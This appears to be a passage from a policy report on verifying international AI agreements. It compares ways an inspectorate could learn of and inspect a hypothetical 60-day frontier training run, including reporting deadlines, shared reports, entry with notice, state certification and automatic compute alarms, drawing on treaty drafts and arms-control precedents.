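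Higher pay would help recruit inspectors. A hundred inspectors would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, compared with $10 million at $100,000. A group of rich countries could afford the difference, though they might find it awkward to pay inspectors more than their own ministers. A $500,000 salary wouldn't match the top of the industry's range, but some people would accept less money for work they thought important.

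Dependence on a firm for access is easier to fix. Evaluators whom a company invites in, as Anthropic does, have some reason to stay on good terms with it, but a legal right of entry would remove that particular pressure.

National authorities face most of the same pressures. They also pay less than the firms, and their officials may want jobs at those firms too. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had spent six years in a public policy role at Meta, became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the selection process lacked safeguards for independence, and the Commission replied that it had no power over such appointments, the broadcaster RTÉ reported. Ireland's justice department was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment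 of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*. A former job isn't evidence of bias, and the same regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion. But citizens of other countries depended on its decisions and had no say in who made them.

Bank supervision offers better evidence on equal treatment. *Supranational supervision* studied the euro area's transfer of some banks from national to central supervision. National supervisors had treated larger banks more favorably. The central supervisor removed this bias and required its banks to hold more capital than locally supervised banks for lending to the same firm. But the study also found that banks' risk models lost information under central supervision. Banks differ from AI developers, and the central supervisor had strong legal powers that an international inspectorate might lack. Still, the result suggests that an inspectorate could treat firms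 in different countries more equally than their separate governments would, though its inspectors may know each firm less well.

A government may also favour a leading AI firm for economic or military reasons, even if none of its officials want a job there. An international inspectorate whose members include the home states of the firm's customers and competitors would face less of this pressure, though its largest funders could exert some of their own.

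Making inspectors less dependent on AI firms can make them more dependent on governments. Staff on loan from a ministry have a career to return to, so they have less need to please an AI company, but they may have other loyalties, as some did at UNSCOM. Permanent international staff depend less on any government, but AI firms are their most likely employers if they leave. An inspectorate could reduce both risks by mixing nationalities within each team and moving inspectors between firms every year or two. A national authority that supervises only one leading AI firm cannot rotate its inspectors this way.

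## Arrangements that combine direct access with a role for governments

Governments want some control over inspections, and an inspectorate needs information that doesn't depend on their goodwill. Five arrangements are meant to give each side part of what it wants. Some come from published AI proposals, and others use rules from other fields.

To compare them, suppose the firm in the 60-day example files its report on 1 March, the day the run starts. As in the earlier calculation of time left, the inspectorate takes seven days to assess the report, then enters after giving 24 hours' notice.

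### Deadlines that turn silence into consent

The smallest change to routing verification through governments is to set deadlines. State A might have 48 hours to forward the firm's report, and state B might have 72 hours to object to a visit. If state B does not object by the deadline, the inspectors may visit.

No published AI proposal seems to contain exactly this rule. The nearest precedent is the chemical weapons challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless member states vote in time to stop it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, puts the deadline on the inspectorate instead. A state must report certain training runs before they start, and they may go ahead if the inspectorate hasn't answered after 30 days. But the inspectorate can extend the period as often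 as it likes, so the deadline protects developers less than it seems to.

In the 60-day example, the inspectorate receives the report by day 2 and asks to visit on day 9. If state B stays silent, inspectors are in the data centre on day 14. Without a deadline, they could still be waiting when the run ends.

A rule that treats a state's silence as consent can authorize access, but if state A never forwards the report, the inspectorate won't know that a deadline has passed. The rule therefore needs to be paired with another measure, such as a duty on the firm to write to the inspectorate itself if it has received no acknowledgement within three days. A state can still refuse before the deadline, but the other members would then see a refusal rather than a delay that might be innocent.

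### One report for two readers

Under the second arrangement, the firm sends the same report to its government and the inspectorate at the same time, much as the largest online platforms already do with their risk assessments. An AI treaty could add state B as a third recipient, since state B will have to let the inspectors in.

The inspectorate would finish its assessment on day 7, two days sooner than with the deadlines. More importantly, state A couldn't reword or lose the report, though it could still add its own comments or intelligence.

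Firms might limit a shared report to what they are willing to tell the reader they trust least. A firm that would tell its own government about a failed safety test might omit it from a report that foreign officials will also read, and then both the government and the foreign officials would learn less.

Drafters could reduce this risk by splitting the report. Everyone would receive the start date, the location, the number of chips and the planned amount of computing. Sensitive details would go into an annex for state A, and the inspectorate would get only a digital fingerprint of it. But state A could refuse to hand over the annex, so it could again withhold the facts that a government is most likely to hide. A better split would keep the annex for technical secrets and put failed safety tests in the common part, with penalties under state A's law for leaving them out.

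### Entry that a government can watch but not stop

Under this arrangement, the inspectorate notifies state B of an inspection, and state B may send an observer but cannot refuse the inspection. The European Commission has roughly this power over online platforms. If the firm has also reported directly, inspectors reach the data centre on day 9. The observer can object if the inspectors exceed their mandate, and can tell state B what they copied.

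*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another MIRI proposal, would station inspectors at the chips from the beginning. Scher and colleagues argue that owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, for instance by not updating a chip's software. Under their plan, inspectors would already be in state B's data centre when the run began.

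A national security exception like the one in American chemical weapons law would undo this arrangement, but a rule in the annotated treaty could limit the damage. If the inspectorate can't get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off. A state that invoked an exception to keep its work secret would then have to stop that work. This rule seems the best available answer, although a government using the chips for defence would probably also refuse to switch them off.

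### Certifying states instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would audit national regulators. It would certify a state if the state had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them. The states themselves would license firms, and Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence:

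- for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- for the firms that train such models
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The 60-day run, at 10²⁵ operations on 4,800 chips, would need licences for the firm, the model and the data centre. State A would presumably issue the first two and state B the third. By day 10 the international organisation would know whether both regulators had passed their last audits, but it might not know that the run was happening.

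Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. The organisation could also make these bans a condition of certification. Each member's law would then punish violators by default, and a government would have to change its law to spare one. Aviation works somewhat like this, since the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of international safety standards. Belfield proposes restricting only chips, so that states without a certified regime couldn't import advanced ones. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

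Trager and colleagues' design deliberately keeps foreign inspectors away from the leading firms, because they think an international body examining those firms would probably spread the firms' techniques. But they would let a state ask the international organisation to monitor firms on its behalf, which could suit a small country that hosts a data centre and has few experts. Such a country might choose direct access because it was cheaper than building a regulator.

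Trade bans work best when the banned country depends on the trade more than the countries imposing the ban do. Members might hesitate to cut themselves off from American AI, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one key state left, others could follow, weakening or ending the regime. They also accept that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

China might see certification as a way to keep it behind in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. That threat might persuade China to join, but few countries could put similar pressure on the United States. Certification would therefore put the most pressure on the least important states,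 unless Washington wanted the regime for its own reasons.

It also covers only civilian AI, so the run would fall outside the system if state A took direct authority over it for military purposes.

### Alarms that no state has to raise

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron, and they want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. They propose a Global AI Monitoring Network, modeled on the 337-facility network that monitors for nuclear tests. It would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with any that firms volunteered. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't require the two countries to trust each other.

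Suppose the firm in the 60-day example files no report, and the data centre's operator has declared that its chips are used only to answer users' questions. The network adds up each week's activity and on day 7 detects 4,800 chips working together. Inspectors give notice and enter on day 9, without anyone having to accuse state A or state B.

False alarms could make this arrangement unworkable. As a rough illustration, suppose the network checks 200 data centres every week, or 10,400 checks a year, and 1% of checks on compliant sites set off a false alarm. That is about 104 a year. If there is one real violation a year, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is genuine. Governments would soon tire of the inspections, or insist on a threshold too high for any alarm to be triggered.

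An alarm could instead lead first to a question for the operator. If the operator could use its logs to explain 95% of the false alarms within a few days, about five would lead to a visit, which an international body could manage. A five-day deadline for the answer would delay the visit in the example from day 9 to day 14. States would also have to agree on the thresholds before they knew whom an alarm would embarrass. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of these thresholds for future work.

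A hidden data centre is harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that the case that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected rests on one analysis. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power.) The 60-day run would need roughly half that many. The survey also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do. Much of the network's data would come from companies in state B, and state B could order them to stop supplying it. A treaty could treat a gap in the data as a warning sign, as long as inspectors still had access to investigate the cause.

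Raw usage data can expose a firm's plans and its customers' habits. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly verify a data centre and run computations there that keep the underlying information private. If the alarm software ran there, the inspectorate would need to see only the alarms.

### Who reports and who inspects in MIRI's drafts

The annotated treaty combines several of these arrangements. It would ban the 60-day run outright, because the treaty limits new training to 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what the run uses. With 480 chips instead of 4,800, the run would fall just under the limit and could go ahead under supervision.

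The state, not the firm, reports such a run. The state must send the inspectorate all the training code and an estimate of how much computing the run involves, and give the inspectorate's staff supervised access to the data. The duty covers runs by anyone within a state's jurisdiction, so states A and B would probably both have to report. That would close the gap in the chemical weapons model, which mainly binds the state where the plant is.

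Inspection is much more direct. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where the inspectorate monitors its use continuously with people, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements or reruns of declared work. The inspectorate can order a pause if a model starts to show worrying abilities. It can also place auditors in high-risk organisations and take reports from whistleblowers, to whom member states must offer asylum.

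A state can't refuse routine monitoring, but it keeps some control over challenge inspections:

- A majority of the 15-member Executive Council must approve each one. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto.
- The state must open the site within 24 hours, but it can reject individual inspectors. The inspectorate is supposed to keep lists of people whom states have already accepted.
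- Each state faces at most 20 a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

The draft presents this procedure as modelled on the chemical convention, but the procedure is weaker in one respect. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, while an AI inspection needs a vote to start, so it wouldn't happen if most of the Council abstained out of caution. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the Council act on the inspectorate's own analysis, so no state has to bring the accusation.

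Scher and colleagues give the two leading powers more control. Their Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, each of which would also verify compliance by its own means. If the Council voted by majority, both members would have to agree, so either country could block a decision against itself. This might be necessary to get them to join, but it would give everyone else less reason to believe the Council's findings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that verification leaks secrets.

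Leaving the annotated treaty takes 12 months, during which a state must give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. This notice period is longer than the longest sensible training run, which Epoch AI's figures suggest is 8.6 months. With only three months' notice, as in the NPT, a state could announce its withdrawal early in a long run and finish the run outside the treaty. A state that meant to cheat might ignore the notice period, in which case the draft allows other members to respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Strikes can also end inspections, as they did in Iran.

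### The US–China paper of November 2026

In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues explore what the two countries could verify together. They first turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, a limit on training might become the claim that state B's data centre used fewer than 10²⁴ operations on training in March.

Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors, cryptographic proofs and monitored chips would be natural ways to check the claim about March under any of the five arrangements. Shih and colleagues think that finding practical arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Later negotiations would therefore largely have to settle who reports, who inspects and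 what a state may refuse.

### The five arrangements compared

The table assumes that each arrangement operates alone and that everyone follows the rules until a state withdraws. For entry with notice, it also assumes the firm reports directly.

| Arrangement | What the inspectorate knows by day 10 | Who can block it | Who holds the firm's secrets | What a withdrawing state can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
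| Deadlines | The forwarded report | Either state, by refusing in time | The states, then the inspectorate | Reports and visits |
| Report to both | The firm's own report, from day 0 | State B can refuse entry | State A and the inspectorate | State A can stop the reports, and state B the visits |
| Entry with notice | The report, and what inspectors have seen since day 9 | Nobody lawfully, though state B can use force | The inspectorate, and perhaps state B's observer | State B can close the data centre, and state A the firm's offices |
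| Certification | Whether both regulators passed their last audits | Either state controls access to its firms | National regulators | Audits, at the risk of trade bans |
| Automatic alarms | An unreported run, from day 7 | State B, by cutting off data or entry | The network holds usage data but not model weights | Data from its territory, but not satellite images or other states' export records |

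Some of these arrangements combine well. Filing with both state A and the inspectorate removes the main weakness of the deadlines, because the inspectorate no longer needs state A to forward anything. An automatic alarm could trigger entry with notice. Certification fits less easily with the others because it is meant to keep the inspectorate out of leading firms, but its trade bans could support any of the other arrangements.

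### Would major powers accept only the weakest version?

A sceptic might accept that all five arrangements work in theory but predict that the United States and China would weaken whichever one they signed. They could set deadlines with no consequences for missing them, send the inspectorate a one-line report, exempt anything related to national security, certify each other without real audits, or set the alarm threshold too high.

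The test-ban talks of 1963 support this prediction. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that the negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and their treaty left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive verification. According to the annotated treaty, the two superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons but did not ban them.

Current diplomacy is less ambitious than any of the five arrangements. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even the dialogue is vulnerable to concerns about access and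 verification.

The best reply to the sceptic is that governments change their minds. In 1987, 24 years after the 1963 treaty, the United States agreed to let the Soviet Union station inspectors outside a private rocket-motor plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The sceptic is probably right that the two governments wouldn't sign such an agreement today, but has a much weaker case that they would refuse after a serious accident.

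Waiting may do more harm with AI than it did with nuclear tests, however. The equivalent of the 1963 bargain would be to limit only training runs large enough for outsiders to detect. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in two years a developer could match the 60-day run with about 530 chips, in a data centre far smaller than any that outsiders have shown they can find.
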